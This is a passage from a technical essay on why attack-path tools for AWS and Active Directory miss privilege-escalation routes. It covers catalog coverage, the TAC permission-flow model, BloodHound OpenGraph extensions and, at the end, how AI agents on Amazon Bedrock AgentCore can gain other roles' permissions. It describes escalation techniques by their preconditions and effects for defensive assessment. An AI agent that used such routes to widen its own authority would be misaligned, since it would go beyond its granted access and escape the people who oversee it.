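Art's ten additions have a similar problem. He added most of them after noticing that Erik Steringer had already put them into PMapper, and later wrote that he had found them by reading PMapper's source code. PMapper then detected seven of the ten, while Pacu and Cloudsplaining detected none of them. PMapper's first place in 2021 depends on those seven, some of which may not have come from PMapper. Without them, it would have found 15 of the remaining 24 techniques, behind Pacu with 21 and Cloudsplaining with 19.

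Art names only one addition as original research, the login key for a running virtual machine. None of the four tools found it in September 2021, nor did any of the three in Unit 42's later run. This is only one case, but it comes closer than the others to showing what users of these tools want to know, which is how the tools handle a technique their developers did not already have.

Coverage also depends on how many techniques are on the list. In 2021, the four tools together found 28 of 31 techniques, or 90%. By the end of 2025, the tools that Datadog evaluated found 38 of 65, or 58%. The two sets of tools may differ, but coverage can drop as the list grows even if no tool gets worse. If each rule matches one entry, a catalog with only Gietzen's 21 rules would cover 100% of the 2018 list, 68% of the 2021 list and about 32% of the 2025 list.

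Let K be the techniques in a test, U all the techniques that work in AWS, and R the techniques in a tool's catalog. If R contains nothing outside K, then:

share of U covered = (share of K covered) × |K| / |U|

The test measures only the first factor on the right. The second is at most 1, and nobody knows its value. A catalog may contain some techniques outside the test, and Art notes that the tools he tested probably detected some he had not included. A score could therefore understate a tool's coverage, but this is unlikely for tools that share their sources with the test, and more than a dozen new techniques in 2026 suggest that |K| was well below |U|.

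As more developers use pathfinding.cloud, scores against it will become less informative. Prowler's developers can turn every entry into a query and reach 100% without learning anything about techniques missing from the catalog. The catalog would still be useful, because users would get warnings about 27 techniques that no evaluated tool detected before. Estimating how many unknown techniques a tool misses would require cases that its developers had not seen, such as new techniques tested before publication.

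The scores also count every technique equally, although some missing rules hide far more routes than others. An organisation that does not use Glue is unaffected if its tool lacks the Glue rules, but PMapper's missing rule for adding oneself to a group could matter in any account with an administrator group.

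## Deriving escalation rules from the full list of AWS operations

Developers can also build a catalog from AWS's published reference, which lists the operations of its services. They can check whether each operation could move permissions from one entity to another and write a rule for each one that could, even if nobody has written about abusing it.

In *Efficient IAM Greybox Penetration Testing*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) took this approach with a tool called TAC. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations by hand and condensed them into 219 rules, which they call permission flow templates. They also used published studies of escalation, including the 21 techniques that Gietzen described for Rhino Security Labs, so TAC's catalog is not independent of the older ones.

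### Permission flow templates

An entity in TAC is anything that can hold permissions, such as a user, a group, a role or a service. Each template is a rule that permissions can flow from one type of entity to another. For example, permissions flow from a group to its members, and from a role to a virtual machine that uses it. The templates fall into five categories, including running code with another identity's role, taking over credentials, and getting one AWS service to change permissions on the attacker's behalf.

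Grouping operations by the entities they connect could help with close variants of known techniques, such as the use of stack sets, which Art found nobody had documented. Creating a stack and creating a stack set both let a role's permissions flow to CloudFormation, so one template could cover both if the reviewer had listed both operations as ways to start the flow.

Shevrin and Margalit's model checker needs a separate logical formula for each operation. Hu and colleagues argue that templates are easier to extend, because a new template requires no change to the detection algorithm.

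### The permission flow graph

TAC represents an AWS configuration as a graph with four parts:

- E is the set of entities.
- F is the set of possible flows, each an ordered pair of entities.
- A gives the set of permissions A(e) that each entity e holds.
- W records whether each flow is currently on or off.

A flow is on if the two entities already have the relationship it needs, such as a user belonging to a group. The arrows point from the group to the user, the opposite of BloodHound's, because they follow the permissions instead of the attacker.

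When a flow is on, the entity at its end receives everything that the entity at its start holds. One round of updating gives an entity e₂ this new set of permissions:

A′(e₂) = A(e₂) ∪ ⋃ {A(e₁) : (e₁, e₂) ∈ F and W(e₁, e₂) = true}

That is, e₂ keeps its existing permissions and gains those of every entity with an active flow to it. TAC repeats the update until it reaches a fixed point, where another round changes nothing. The process must stop because the permission sets only grow and a finite graph has a finite number of permissions.

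The result shows which permissions each entity holds before any attack. An attacker who controls an entity u can use u's permissions to change the graph. Some permissions, such as the right to add a user to a group, enable a flow, while others, such as the right to attach a policy to a user, add a permission directly to an entity's set. TAC recomputes the fixed point after each change. The configuration contains an escalation if some sequence of changes gives u a target permission it lacked at the start.

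In this model, an attacker never loses anything by using a permission, so TAC can apply the available changes in any order until nothing new appears. The running time therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. Hu and colleagues present this as an advantage over model checking, where the number of states can explode.

The speed depends on the monotonicity assumption. TAC's graph cannot represent a step that grants one permission and removes another. It also cannot represent deny statements or conditions, so whoever prepares the input must work out their effects first.

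### The Capital One example

In 2019 an intruder reached the data of about 100 million Capital One credit card applications and accounts in AWS storage. Hu and colleagues illustrate TAC with a small configuration based on that breach. It has three permissions:

- P1 allows its holder to read a storage area with sensitive data. This is the target.
- P2 allows its holder to give P1 to Role 1.
- P3 allows its holder to assume Role 1.

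The attacker controls Service 1, a virtual machine that runs with Role 2. The two users belong to Group 1. User 1 also has Role 1, and User 2 has Role 2. The permissions spread as follows:

| Entity | Granted directly | At the first fixed point | After Service 1 uses P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role 1 | P1, P2 | P1, P2 | P1, P2 |
| Role 2 | P3 | P3 | P3 |
| Group 1 | P2 | P2 | P2 |
| User 1 | none | P1, P2 | P1, P2 |
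| User 2 | none | P2, P3 | P2, P3 |
| Service 1 | none | P3 | P1, P2, P3 |

Service 1 receives P3 from Role 2. When the attacker uses P3, the flow from Role 1 to Service 1 switches on, and the next update gives Service 1 everything Role 1 holds, including P1. User 2 also holds P3 and could take the same step.

If TAC had no template for flows from roles to services, Service 1 would never receive P3 from Role 2. TAC would report no escalation, even though the AWS permissions would be the same.

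Hu and colleagues call their example a simplified version of the Capital One breach, but it adds a second role and a step between the two roles. According to Krebs on Security (2019), the intruder got a misconfigured web firewall to make requests on the intruder's behalf. This gave access to the metadata service, which supplies AWS servers with temporary credentials. The firewall's permissions already let it list and read the files in storage. The FBI complaint quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance also describes a single role, whose credentials gave access to Capital One's folders.

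The extra role makes the example fit TAC's definition of escalation, which counts only permissions that the attacker's entity lacks at the start. Capital One's firewall server already had access to the files. The intruder gained control of the server through a software flaw and then used permissions it was meant to have, so TAC would have had no escalation to find from that starting point. A check for servers with excessive permissions would have been more relevant, and NCC Group lists one among PMapper's built-in analyses.

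### Searching with partial information

Many companies are reluctant to give an outside security firm their full permission data. TAC can therefore also work from the customer's answers to individual questions, each about whether a particular entity has a particular permission. The customer may decline to answer a question and sets a limit on the number of questions, called the query budget.

TAC starts by marking almost every combination of entity and permission as unknown. If the customer answers yes, TAC records that the entity can hold the permission and updates the flows. If the customer answers no, the combination stays unknown, because the entity might still gain the permission during an attack. This is an open-world reading of the data, in Reiter's sense.

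A neural network chooses the questions. Hu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The network loses one point for each question, so it learns to find an escalation with as few questions as possible. They trained a separate network for each type of entity an attacker might start from.

TAC doesn't apply the open-world reading to its final report. If the budget runs out before TAC finds an escalation, it reports that it found no issue. A customer could get the same report because no route exists, because the catalog lacks a template, or because TAC needed one more answer. BloodHound, by contrast, returns an error when an unlimited search reaches its computing limit.

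### Test results

Hu and colleagues compared TAC with PMapper, Pacu and Cloudsplaining on synthetic cases from their own generator, public cases from IAM Vulnerable, and real cases from a security startup. The counts below come from the version of the study that preceded their current benchmark. The counts for the three older tools are calculated from the published miss rates.

| Escalations found | 500 synthetic cases | 31 public cases | 2 real cases |
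|---|---|---|---|
| TAC with full data | 500 | 31 | 2 |
| TAC with questions | 362 (up to 100 questions) | 31 (up to 20) | 2 (up to 60) |
| PMapper | about 440 | 22 | 0 |
| Pacu | about 400 | 21 | 0 |
| Cloudsplaining | about 370 | 19 | 0 |

TAC's perfect score on the synthetic cases follows from how Hu and colleagues generated them. According to an early version of their study, the generator creates entities of up to five types, connects them using the 219 templates, and assigns permissions at random. It then picks a starting entity and a target permission, and checks for an escalation using TAC's own definition. If there is none, it discards the configuration and starts again. Every case is therefore already an escalation under TAC's model. The score confirms that the detector works as designed, but it can't show whether a template is missing.

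The public cases are a fairer comparison. With full data, TAC found all 31, including the three that no tool had found in 2021. But Art had published all of them by then, so any catalog built later could have included them.

The results with questions are less impressive than they look. Each public case allowed at most 27 different questions, so a budget of 20 covered most of the possible questions. With 10 questions, TAC found 23 of the 31 cases, only one more than PMapper. Hu and colleagues report a 3% miss rate for that run, but TAC missed 8 cases, or 26%.

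The two real cases are the best evidence that TAC's templates add something in practice, because all three older tools missed both. But two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate. A tool that finds only 22% of such cases would still find both about once in twenty attempts.

Hu and colleagues did not measure false positives because they considered every escalation reported by the compared tools to be real. In Art's tests at Bishop Fox, however, each of the three older tools could report escalations that did not work. The only errors the comparison shows are therefore missed escalations.

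### Why 2,500 tasks do not test for unknown techniques

The current version of the study introduces TAC-Bench, a benchmark of 2,500 tasks, each with a configuration, a starting entity and a target permission. Hu and colleagues generated the tasks from documents about known escalation techniques, including Gietzen's 2018 article, and say they match real cases in scale and complexity. Tools can get different results on the same technique in a larger configuration or a longer chain, so the benchmark can expose weaknesses that IAM Vulnerable's simple cases do not.

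As in the earlier AWS tests, the score measures only how well a tool handles documented techniques. Increasing the number of tasks from 31 to 2,500 makes that measurement more precise, but a tool still loses no points for lacking a rule for an undocumented technique.

A more informative test would use techniques published after Hu and colleagues had fixed their templates, such as the dozen or more that Art found in 2026. If the templates covered most of them, that would be strong evidence for reviewing every operation. If not, the missed techniques would show whether the reviewers had overlooked an operation or AWS had added it later.

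### The conflict over PMapper

Hu and colleagues' description of PMapper is inconsistent with other evidence, including their own results. Their comparison table credits PMapper with only one of the five categories, and with no techniques for running code or taking over credentials. Bishop Fox's 2021 results include 12 such techniques that PMapper detected:

| Kind of technique | What PMapper detected | Number |
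|---|---|---|
| Taking over credentials | Creating an access key or a login password for another user | 2 |
| Running code on a new resource | Passing a role to a virtual machine, Lambda, CodeBuild or SageMaker | 7 |
| Running code on an existing resource | Editing a Lambda function, or controlling a server through AWS's remote management service | 3 |

NCC Group, which develops PMapper, describes the same abilities. According to PMapper's GitHub page, the tool detects a user who lacks permission to read a stored file but could launch a virtual machine that has it. NCC Group also lists escalation through the remote management service among the built-in checks.

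Hu and colleagues report that PMapper missed 29% of the 31 public cases in their own test, so it found 22. Without the 12 techniques above, it would have found only 10 and missed 68%. The comparison table is therefore wrong if it is meant to show which techniques PMapper detects.

The error may come from how PMapper draws its graph. Its nodes are only users and roles, and an edge means that one can get access to another. If a user can start a virtual machine with an administrator's role, PMapper draws an edge from the user to the role, and the machine does not appear as a node. Someone who looked only at the graph could conclude that PMapper covers only logins between users and roles.

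Part of the criticism is correct. Hu and colleagues note that PMapper ignores some attacks that change policy versions. In Art's test, PMapper detected a user who could write a new version of a policy but missed one who could switch back to an older, more permissive version.

The 29% figure may also be out of date. Hu and colleagues' totals for all three tools exactly match Art's from September 2021. In Unit 42's later run on the same cases, PMapper missed 23%. Hu and colleagues may have run an older version or reused Art's totals. TAC with full data would still lead on these cases, but by seven techniques instead of nine.

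### How complete a review of every operation can be

Hu and colleagues describe TAC's coverage as comprehensive. A review of every operation would justify that description if it met three conditions:

- The documentation lists every operation that can move permissions and describes its effects correctly.
- The reviewers judge every operation correctly.
- Every escalation breaks down into steps that the reviewers can recognise by looking at one operation at a time.

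Documentation mostly describes what a service is supposed to do. For example, a reader could not have inferred from Microsoft's documentation that the check that would have prevented BadSuccessor was missing. A review of AWS's documentation would miss a similar flaw in an AWS service, and someone would have to test the service to find it.

Manual judgment also produces errors at this scale. If the reviewers were right about 99.9% of 14,000 operations, they would still have misjudged 14. Most of their decisions were negative. The earlier version of the study lists 72 common entity types (users, groups, roles and 69 kinds of service), which form 5,184 ordered pairs. If each template represents one pair, the 219 templates cover about 4% of them. A technique the reviewers missed could be in any of the other 96%, or involve a service too uncommon to be listed.

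Combinations of permissions are easy to miss because each permission may look harmless alone, as with the two behind DCSync. Starting an AWS virtual machine with someone else's role also takes two permissions, one to start the machine and one to pass the role. Each attack step in TAC's formal definition uses a single permission, so someone would have to notice this combination and add it to the graph as one combined permission. Chains are easier because the repeated updates connect steps that the reviewers considered separately.

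The review also covers only the operations that existed when it was done. Earlier versions of the study already had 219 templates, and the number has stayed the same even though AWS has continued to add services. But a full review is easier to update than a catalog based on published techniques, because developers can compare AWS's current list of operations with the one they reviewed to find the new operations they still have to examine. Nobody can make such a list of unpublished techniques. The comparison would not show whether AWS had changed what an existing operation does, so developers would have to check for that separately.

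TAC covers only AWS. Hu and colleagues suggest that its method of asking questions would work for other cloud platforms, but someone would first have to review the operations of Azure or Google Cloud and write new templates. TAC automates the search and the choice of questions, but people still write the rules. Art's AI-assisted search for new AWS techniques came closer to automating the review of operations.

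### Choosing services and pooling credentials

SpecterOps selected services for its 2026 AWS product from its client work and put more effort into deciding whether AWS would permit each step. The product evaluates identity and resource policies together with role-assumption rules and the limits on individual identities or whole organisations. TAC's formal model leaves most of this out. SpecterOps' product should therefore misjudge less often whether a known technique works in a particular account, while TAC's wider review makes it more likely to include an obscure one. No published comparison tests the two on the same accounts.

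*SkyEye* (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025) addresses missing data instead of missing rules. A penetration tester may hold several AWS credentials that can each read only part of the permission data. Existing tools generally examine the account through one credential at a time. SkyEye combines what all the credentials can read and also follows the roles they can assume. In the notation used earlier, this enlarges D and leaves R unchanged.

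Nguyen and colleagues also point out that an escalation may require permissions held by two different principals. Suppose that one stolen account may pass an administrator's role to a program and another may change the program's settings, and that the attack needs both. Searches from each account separately would find nothing, even with the right rule in the catalog. If Reach({s₁, s₂}; R, D) is what an attacker who starts with both accounts can reach, then:

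Reach(s₁; R, D) ∪ Reach(s₂; R, D) ⊆ Reach({s₁, s₂}; R, D)

When a rule needs several permissions, two accounts together can reach more than they can separately. To find these extra routes, an analyst has to start the search from both accounts together, and the tool has to let a rule combine their permissions.

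## Edges that users add for other systems and local software

An attack path can leave one vendor's products and return to them at a higher privilege level. Suppose a developer has no power over Entra ID but can change code on GitHub, a service where companies store and build software. If GitHub runs a program from that code that can log in as a powerful Entra application, the developer can rewrite the program to gain the application's permissions. BloodHound's March 2026 edges for federated credentials cover the step from GitHub to Entra ID. Without data about GitHub, the graph has no edge from the developer to the code, so the tool reports no path.

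Kohler (2025), in *BloodHound v8*, gives other examples from his work as SpecterOps' chief product officer. Contractors get access through Okta, a login service that many companies use instead of Microsoft's, and engineers gain privileges through badly configured AWS roles. He also describes a drawback of using a separate tool for each system. Datadog built KubeHound, an attack-path tool for Kubernetes (software that runs programs across groups of servers), because adding a new system to BloodHound was too difficult. As a result, both tools missed paths from AWS roles into Kubernetes.

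A graph that contains both systems can show attack paths between them only if it also has edges that connect them, such as one from a person's directory account to the same person's login on a database.

### What a user supplies to OpenGraph

SpecterOps released OpenGraph with BloodHound 8.0 on 29 July 2025. It lets users load objects and edges from any system into BloodHound without changing BloodHound's code. The user writes a collector, in any programming language, that produces a file containing a list of objects and a list of edges. Each object has an identifier, one or more types and any properties the user wants to record. Each edge has a type, a start and an end, so the user decides its direction. BloodHound stores all this alongside the directory data.

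At first, BloodHound's pathfinding did not use these edges, so analysts had to write their own queries to find routes through them. Version 9.0, released in April 2026, added a second file, the extension definition schema, which lists the extension's object and edge types and marks each edge type as traversable or not. Pathfinding works only on data with a matching schema, which SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Overview* calls a structured graph. The overview calls data without a matching schema a generic graph.

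According to SpecterOps' *graph definition*, the mark applies to a whole edge type, so a user cannot mark individual edges as usable. If a permission gives control only in some circumstances, the collector has to identify those cases and create a separate type of edge for them.

Robbins sets three requirements for anyone who designs such a model:

- **Every object needs a universally unique identifier.** Usernames and email addresses are poor choices. BloodHound itself once identified objects by names that turned out not to be unique. If two different objects share an identifier, BloodHound may merge them, and a path into one can then continue along the edges of the other.
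- **New types need new names.** MemberOf already has a meaning in Active Directory, so an AWS model might use AWS_MemberOf.
- **The edges must form paths between objects that have no direct edge.** Otherwise, Robbins writes, the user should choose an ordinary relational database.

BloodHound can enforce the second requirement by rejecting a schema whose type names lack the extension's own prefix. Checking names and format cannot show whether an edge marked as traversable works in the real system. Robbins wants designers to study real networks carefully before assuming that a setting is common. SpecterOps could draw on hundreds of Active Directory environments for this, but a user who models a company's own system may have seen only one.

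### From Active Directory through SQL Server and back

Microsoft SQL Server, a database system, has its own permissions. A Windows account can have a login on the server, and the login can belong to roles or hold permissions directly. Some logins can impersonate others. Administrators can also link one database server to another, so someone on the first can run commands on the second.

Thompson, in *MSSQLHound*, provides a collector for this system. SpecterOps' *Adding MSSQL to BloodHound with OpenGraph* (2025) describes how he designed it, with seven new object types and 37 new edge types. NetSPI's *ADPathFinder*, which introduces a tool for reporting paths across several systems, traces the following example in a training network:

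| From | To | How the attacker takes the step | Collector that supplies the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.REPORTER, an Active Directory user | j.reporter, a SQL Server login | The user's Windows account has this login | MSSQLHound |
| j.reporter | ReportSvc, another login | j.reporter may impersonate ReportSvc | MSSQLHound |
| ReportSvc | sccmdb.training.local, a linked server | The link carries commands to the second server | MSSQLHound |
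| sccmdb.training.local | SCCM | The machine has a role in SCCM | ConfigManBearPig |

SCCM is Microsoft's system for installing software and settings on large numbers of Windows machines. An attacker who controls its main database can take over the whole SCCM installation, and the machines that SCCM manages usually belong to the domain. An attack path through SCCM can therefore lead back into Active Directory and give the attacker control of many of its computers.

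The example needs three collectors. SharpHound supplies J.REPORTER's account but none of the edges in the table. Adding MSSQLHound extends the path to the linked server, but the path stops there unless someone also runs ConfigManBearPig. An analyst who ran only the first two might conclude that J.REPORTER could reach only one more database.

The third step also depends on which login the link uses on the second server. To decide whether the link gives full control there, the collector has to trace that login's roles, the roles that contain those roles, and so on. Under Thompson's rule, a traversable edge should give the attacker enough control of the end object to follow every edge that leaves it, so a link that allows only a few harmless queries would not qualify.

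The MSSQLHound collector makes six edge types traversable unless the user turns this off, including stored credentials and plain links between servers. Its program documentation on pkg.go.dev describes these edges as "possible (not guaranteed) attack paths". In its built-in catalog, SpecterOps tries to avoid traversable edges that attackers cannot always use. A graph that includes MSSQLHound data can therefore contain edges drawn under both policies, and a reader cannot tell from a path's length or shape how certain each step is.

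### Mistakes in a carefully tested collector

Thompson tested SQL Server's permissions one by one. For each, he recorded whether an attacker could abuse it, which edge it should produce and what else had to be true. This approach, like Hu and colleagues' review of AWS operations, can reveal unpublished techniques, and Thompson reports finding several new attack paths during the project. He regrets not keeping better notes on what did not work, because he repeated some of those tests. Such notes would also help others check whether he had wrongly rejected a permission.

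He then built a set of test objects in SQL Server and checked automatically whether the collector drew the right edges. The tests exposed errors of both kinds:

| What the early version did | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Read an entry that denies a permission as one that grants it | False path |
| Treated disabled logins as usable | False path |
| Drew an edge to the whole server when an attacker would gain only one login | False path |
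| Connected computer accounts to their logins, but not user accounts | Missed path |
| Overlooked some powerful permissions and nested roles on linked servers | Missed path |
| Overlooked a database setting that let users act as a powerful owner in some cases | Missed path |

The fourth error would have removed the first edge in NetSPI's example, hiding the entire route that starts at J.REPORTER. The rule for such edges existed and the collector could read the data, but the code applied the rule to the wrong set of accounts.

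Thompson found these errors because he knew what the correct graph for his test objects should look like. A user who runs an untested collector on a large network has no correct graph to compare the results with.

### The manager field

Some edges depend on software that only one organisation uses. In a September thread, SpecterOps (2025) described a customer whose internal portal let managers reset their subordinates' passwords. Each user account in Active Directory has a field that names the user's manager. This is normally only contact information, but at this company it determined who could take over whose account.

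Suppose Alice manages Bob, who belongs to Server Admins. An intruder who controls Alice's account can open the portal, reset Bob's password and log in as him. This has the same effect as ForceChangePassword, but Active Directory contains no entry that gives Alice any right over Bob. The portal probably makes the change through its own account, which does have that right. BloodHound could then show that the portal's account controls Bob, but it would have no edge from Alice to the portal.

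Martin Sohn Christensen of SpecterOps helped the customer add a new edge type, ManagerOf. For a manager m and a user u, the full rule would be:

NamesAsManager(u, m) and PortalCanReset(u) → ManagerOf(m, u)

The edge runs from manager to subordinate because the manager has control over the subordinate, although the field points the other way. Christensen's script, ManagerOfHound, finds every user with a manager, looks up the manager's account and writes the edge to an OpenGraph file. Once the edges were loaded, the customer could check that nobody managed a person with more privileged access than their own.

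The script tests only the first condition, so someone who knows the portal has to confirm the second. If the portal blocked password resets for administrators, for instance, the edge from Alice to Bob would be false. The right to edit the manager field may also need its own rule, because anyone who has it could escalate by naming an account they control as Bob's manager and then using the portal.

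SpecterOps could not sensibly put ManagerOf in BloodHound's standard catalog, because in a company without such a portal the edge would create a false path from every manager to each of their subordinates. Even if SpecterOps knew every technique that works in Microsoft's products, it could not tell from directory data which companies have a portal or what the portal allows.

By contrast, SpecterOps supplies a password-reset edge for Okta. According to SpecterOps' *Edge Schema*, the edge comes from named permissions in Okta's custom roles. Those permissions mean the same thing for every Okta customer, so one rule works for all of them.

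### The extensions available in 2026

SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Library* listed 37 attack-path projects in May 2026. SpecterOps staff maintained 17 of them, and outside developers maintained the other 20. The last column below shows the status in November 2026.

| Maintainer | What the extensions cover | Included by default |
|---|---|---|
| SpecterOps staff | GitHub, Okta, Jamf | In the paid edition only |
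| SpecterOps staff | SQL Server, SCCM, network shares, System Center Operations Manager, 1Password, Atlassian, Duo, PingOne, Snowflake, leaked credentials, the manager field, custom Active Directory attributes, two Entra ID login features | No |
| NetSPI staff | Salesforce, Oracle's cloud | No |
| ProSec staff | SSH servers, Windows scheduled tasks | No |
| Staff of other companies | AWS (Virtue Security), CyberArk (Siemens Healthineers), GitHub (CorvraLabs), GitLab (Compass Security), machine-learning infrastructure (Armadin), runZero (runZero), Windows user profiles (Omada Technologies) | No |
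| Mor David | VMware vCenter, network topology | No |
| Other individuals | Ansible (Ramoreik and s-lck), Exchange (Filip Wozniak), FreeIPA (Samuel Bovy), Google Cloud (Faiz Karim), Salesforce (Kaden Butt), SCCM (Dave Cossa), escalation within a Windows machine (Arun Nair) | No |

In March, SpecterOps' *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft* (2026) announced the three official extensions in the first row. Users of the free Community Edition have to install even these by hand. Users of both editions have to do the same with SpecterOps' extension for SCIM, a standard for copying accounts between systems.

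An entry in the library is weak evidence of quality. SpecterOps warns that it has not reviewed any of the linked code, including code by its own employees. The list also doesn't show which projects provide a schema. In August 2026, saluc28 complained in *bhgraph* that developers working in Go had no shared library for schemas, so each had to write that part from scratch. A collector without a schema can still fill the database with correct edges that pathfinding never follows.

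In September 2026 SpecterOps added a Marketplace page, where users can search for extensions, to the paid edition, and in November it added the page to the Community Edition. This makes extensions easier to find, but users still have to know which of their systems could contain part of an attack path.

### Faster additions and uneven catalogs

The main gain is speed. Kohler reports that work which used to take SpecterOps' researchers weeks or months now takes hours. With help from AI assistants, Thompson had a first collector for SQL Server's permissions within hours, but the complicated edges came later, and he redesigned the whole model a few weeks before his deadline. OpenGraph removes the wait for SpecterOps to accept a new edge, but someone still has to find out when the technique works and write a rule that tests for the right conditions.

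Being able to add edges also doesn't mean that anyone will add a particular one. Users have been able to write their own BadSuccessor edge since July 2025, ten weeks after Gordon published the technique, but none of the 37 descriptions in the May 2026 library mentions BadSuccessor. A company may have written an edge for it privately, but that edge would not appear in other companies' graphs.

The edge catalog can therefore differ between two organisations that run the same version of BloodHound. In the earlier notation, R now consists of the built-in rules and the extensions each organisation has added. To identify the catalog behind a no-path result, a reader now needs to know which extensions and collectors the organisation used, and their versions, as well as the BloodHound version. SpecterOps advises users to update an extension and its collector together, because each has its own version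 number and mismatched versions may not work properly. Only the three pre-installed extensions update automatically.

Border edges can also be wrong or missing. Since March 2026, a collector has been able to connect objects in different systems by matching a property such as an email address, username or hostname. This helps when the systems share no better identifier. But if a new employee inherits a former colleague's email address and the old account still exists in one system, a match on that address could join two people's accounts. If someone's address differs between the systems, the match fails and the path stops at the border.

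The false edges can affect results far from the system the user modelled. A mistaken edge from a common database login to an SCCM server could connect thousands of directory users to every machine that SCCM manages. An organisation can limit the damage by loading a new extension into a separate copy of BloodHound first and checking a sample of its edges against the real system. The same kind of testing caught MSSQLHound's errors.

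Missing extensions are harder to detect. If a company uses SQL Server but nobody has run MSSQLHound, a search from J.REPORTER to SCCM returns the same result as if no database login existed. The same happens if someone loads the data without the schema, or deletes the schema later. Deleting the schema leaves every object and edge in the database but turns the data back into a generic graph, so pathfinding can stop returning a path even though neither the data nor the real permissions have changed.

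Since July 2026, BloodHound's data-quality page has shown how many objects of each type an extension has loaded. An administrator can use these counts to notice that an Okta collection failed or that an expected object type is missing. But the counts do not show whether the edges between objects are right, and the page cannot list systems that nobody has connected. To cover those systems, the administrator needs an inventory from outside BloodHound that includes internal tools such as the password portal, and has to ask who can use each system to change an account, run code or read a credential.

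## What a missing path says about an AI agent's authority

AI agents belong in that inventory too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. To act in a company's systems, it needs an identity, usually a service account or a cloud role, and an attack-path tool can search from that identity just as it can from Alice's account. Suppose an administrator wants an agent to work in an AWS account that also holds payroll records, and first searches for a path from the agent's identity to those records and finds none. The reliability of that result depends partly on whether the tool has rules for the services that agents use, many of which are new.

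### Granted and reachable authority

An agent's granted authority is what its own policies allow. Its reachable authority also includes everything it could gain control of by using those permissions. The two can differ widely in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running AI agents. Each agent there runs with a role and can also use a code interpreter, which executes whatever code it receives and can have a different role.

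AWS supplies a starter toolkit that sets up an agent and creates its role automatically. In late 2025 Unit 42 found that these default roles gave each agent permissions over other agents' resources throughout the account:

| Default permission | What one agent could reach |
|---|---|
| Read and change stored memory | Other agents' conversations with their users |
| Use code interpreters | The permissions of every interpreter's role |
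| Download container images, which hold programs and their files | The code of other agents and of unrelated programs |
| Invoke agents | Other agents, including ones with more access |

An agent needs a memory's identifier to read it, but Unit 42 found one inside an image that the default role could download.

A reviewer who sees that an agent may use code interpreters still has to look up each interpreter's role to know what the agent can reach. If ten agents have default roles and someone adds an interpreter with an administrator's role, all ten may be able to act as administrators, even though their policies haven't changed. AWS told Unit 42 that nobody should use the default roles in production, and added a warning to its documentation.

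### The AgentCore code interpreter

An agent can also gain another role's permissions in an account that has no code interpreters yet. Datadog Security Labs lists this technique in pathfinding.cloud as bedrock-001.

- **Precondition:** the agent's role may pass another role to AgentCore, and may create and run a code interpreter.
- **Effect:** code that the agent supplies runs with the other role's permissions.

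For an agent's role a and another role r, a tool could use this rule:

CanPass(a, r) and CanCreateAndRunInterpreter(a) and TrustsAgentCore(r) → Controls(a, r)

The last condition comes from r's trust policy, which determines who may assume r. AWS's *Resource and session management* recommends a trust policy that lets only AgentCore resources in one account assume r, but this does not stop an agent in that account. The escalation fails if a deny statement or other limit blocks the operations, and the agent gains nothing unless r has some permission that a lacks.

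The interpreter's network setting also affects how much of the role's access code can use. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* reports that code could use all of the role's permissions over AWS with the "Public" setting. The "Sandbox" setting blocked many requests, but several operations on stored files still worked. The setting is a weak safeguard against bedrock-001 because whoever creates the interpreter chooses it.

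In a hypothetical account, AgentCore can assume six roles, and the agent can pass four of them. One of those four can read the payroll records.

| Rule in the catalog | Roles the agent appears to control | Path to the payroll records |
|---|---|---|
| None for AgentCore | 0 | No |
| Checks only which roles AgentCore may assume | 6 | Yes |
| Checks all the prerequisites | 4 | Yes |

The looser rule gives the right answer to the payroll question here, but it also draws two false edges. If one of those two roles held the payroll permission, the path would be false too.

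An agent that deploys other agents could easily have broad permission to pass roles. For example, a sample policy in AWS's AgentCore documentation allows its holder to pass any role whose name starts with "AmazonBedrockAgentCore".

AWS released a preview of AgentCore on 16 July 2025, and Datadog published its catalog 154 days later. PMapper has no rule for the technique. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) lists the ten services that BloodHound's paid edition modelled when its AWS support began, and AgentCore is not among them. Either tool could have returned a no-path result for the agent in the example.

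Adding bedrock-001 would still leave gaps. An agent that may use an existing interpreter with its own role does not need permission to pass a role, so the rule above does not match. Detecting that version requires a second rule and a collector that reads the existing interpreters. Other AgentCore resources also run with a role, and creating any of them with a powerful role can have the same effect. Elastic's rule for detecting possible attacks in AWS logs, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, therefore covers agent runtimes, browsers and harnesses as well as code interpreters.

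### What the administrator can state

A no-path result for the agent supports a statement like this: "In data collected on 1 October 2026, this version of the tool, with these extensions, found no path from the agent's role to the payroll records." In the earlier notation, t ∉ Reach(a; R, D), where R is that version's catalog and D is the data collected on that date. The administrator should keep the version numbers and collection date with the result, because the same search could return a different result after an update.

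The search's start and target need the same care. If the agent also holds a GitHub key, a search from its AWS role alone covers only part of its authority. The target can also be narrower than a reader expects. Datadog's *AWS IAM role without administrative access has a direct privilege-escalation path* describes a commercial rule for roles that can escalate directly to an administrator. A role that passes this check might still reach an administrator in two steps, or reach the payroll records without becoming an administrator.

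The date matters even when an organisation changes nothing. Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for people who manage agents in Entra ID, and its documentation said the role covered only agent-related objects. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that people with the role could also take over service principals, the identities of applications, that were unrelated to agents. Silverfort told Microsoft on 1 March 2026 and Microsoft fixed the flaw on 9 April, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026). A tool that followed Microsoft's documentation would have missed those paths before the fix and correctly left them out afterwards.

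Vendors do not always state these limits. In a product brief, SpecterOps (2026) claims that its AWS coverage shows where an adversary can go "given everything in place across your environment". Kohler is more careful, announcing analysis across platforms "where connecting relationships are present and modeled", so the results depend on the catalog.

In SpecterOps' *The State of APM* (2025), Elad Shamir explains that BloodHound covers three or four major kinds of relayed login, but that many others exist. He adds that some techniques are hard to express as nodes and edges. An agent with an Active Directory service account could therefore have a path through a kind of relay that BloodHound does not cover.

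### Agent identities in Entra ID and BloodHound

Microsoft built Entra Agent ID on the objects Entra already used for applications and users. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes the additions, which include agent identities, agent users and blueprints. A blueprint can have many agent identities attached.

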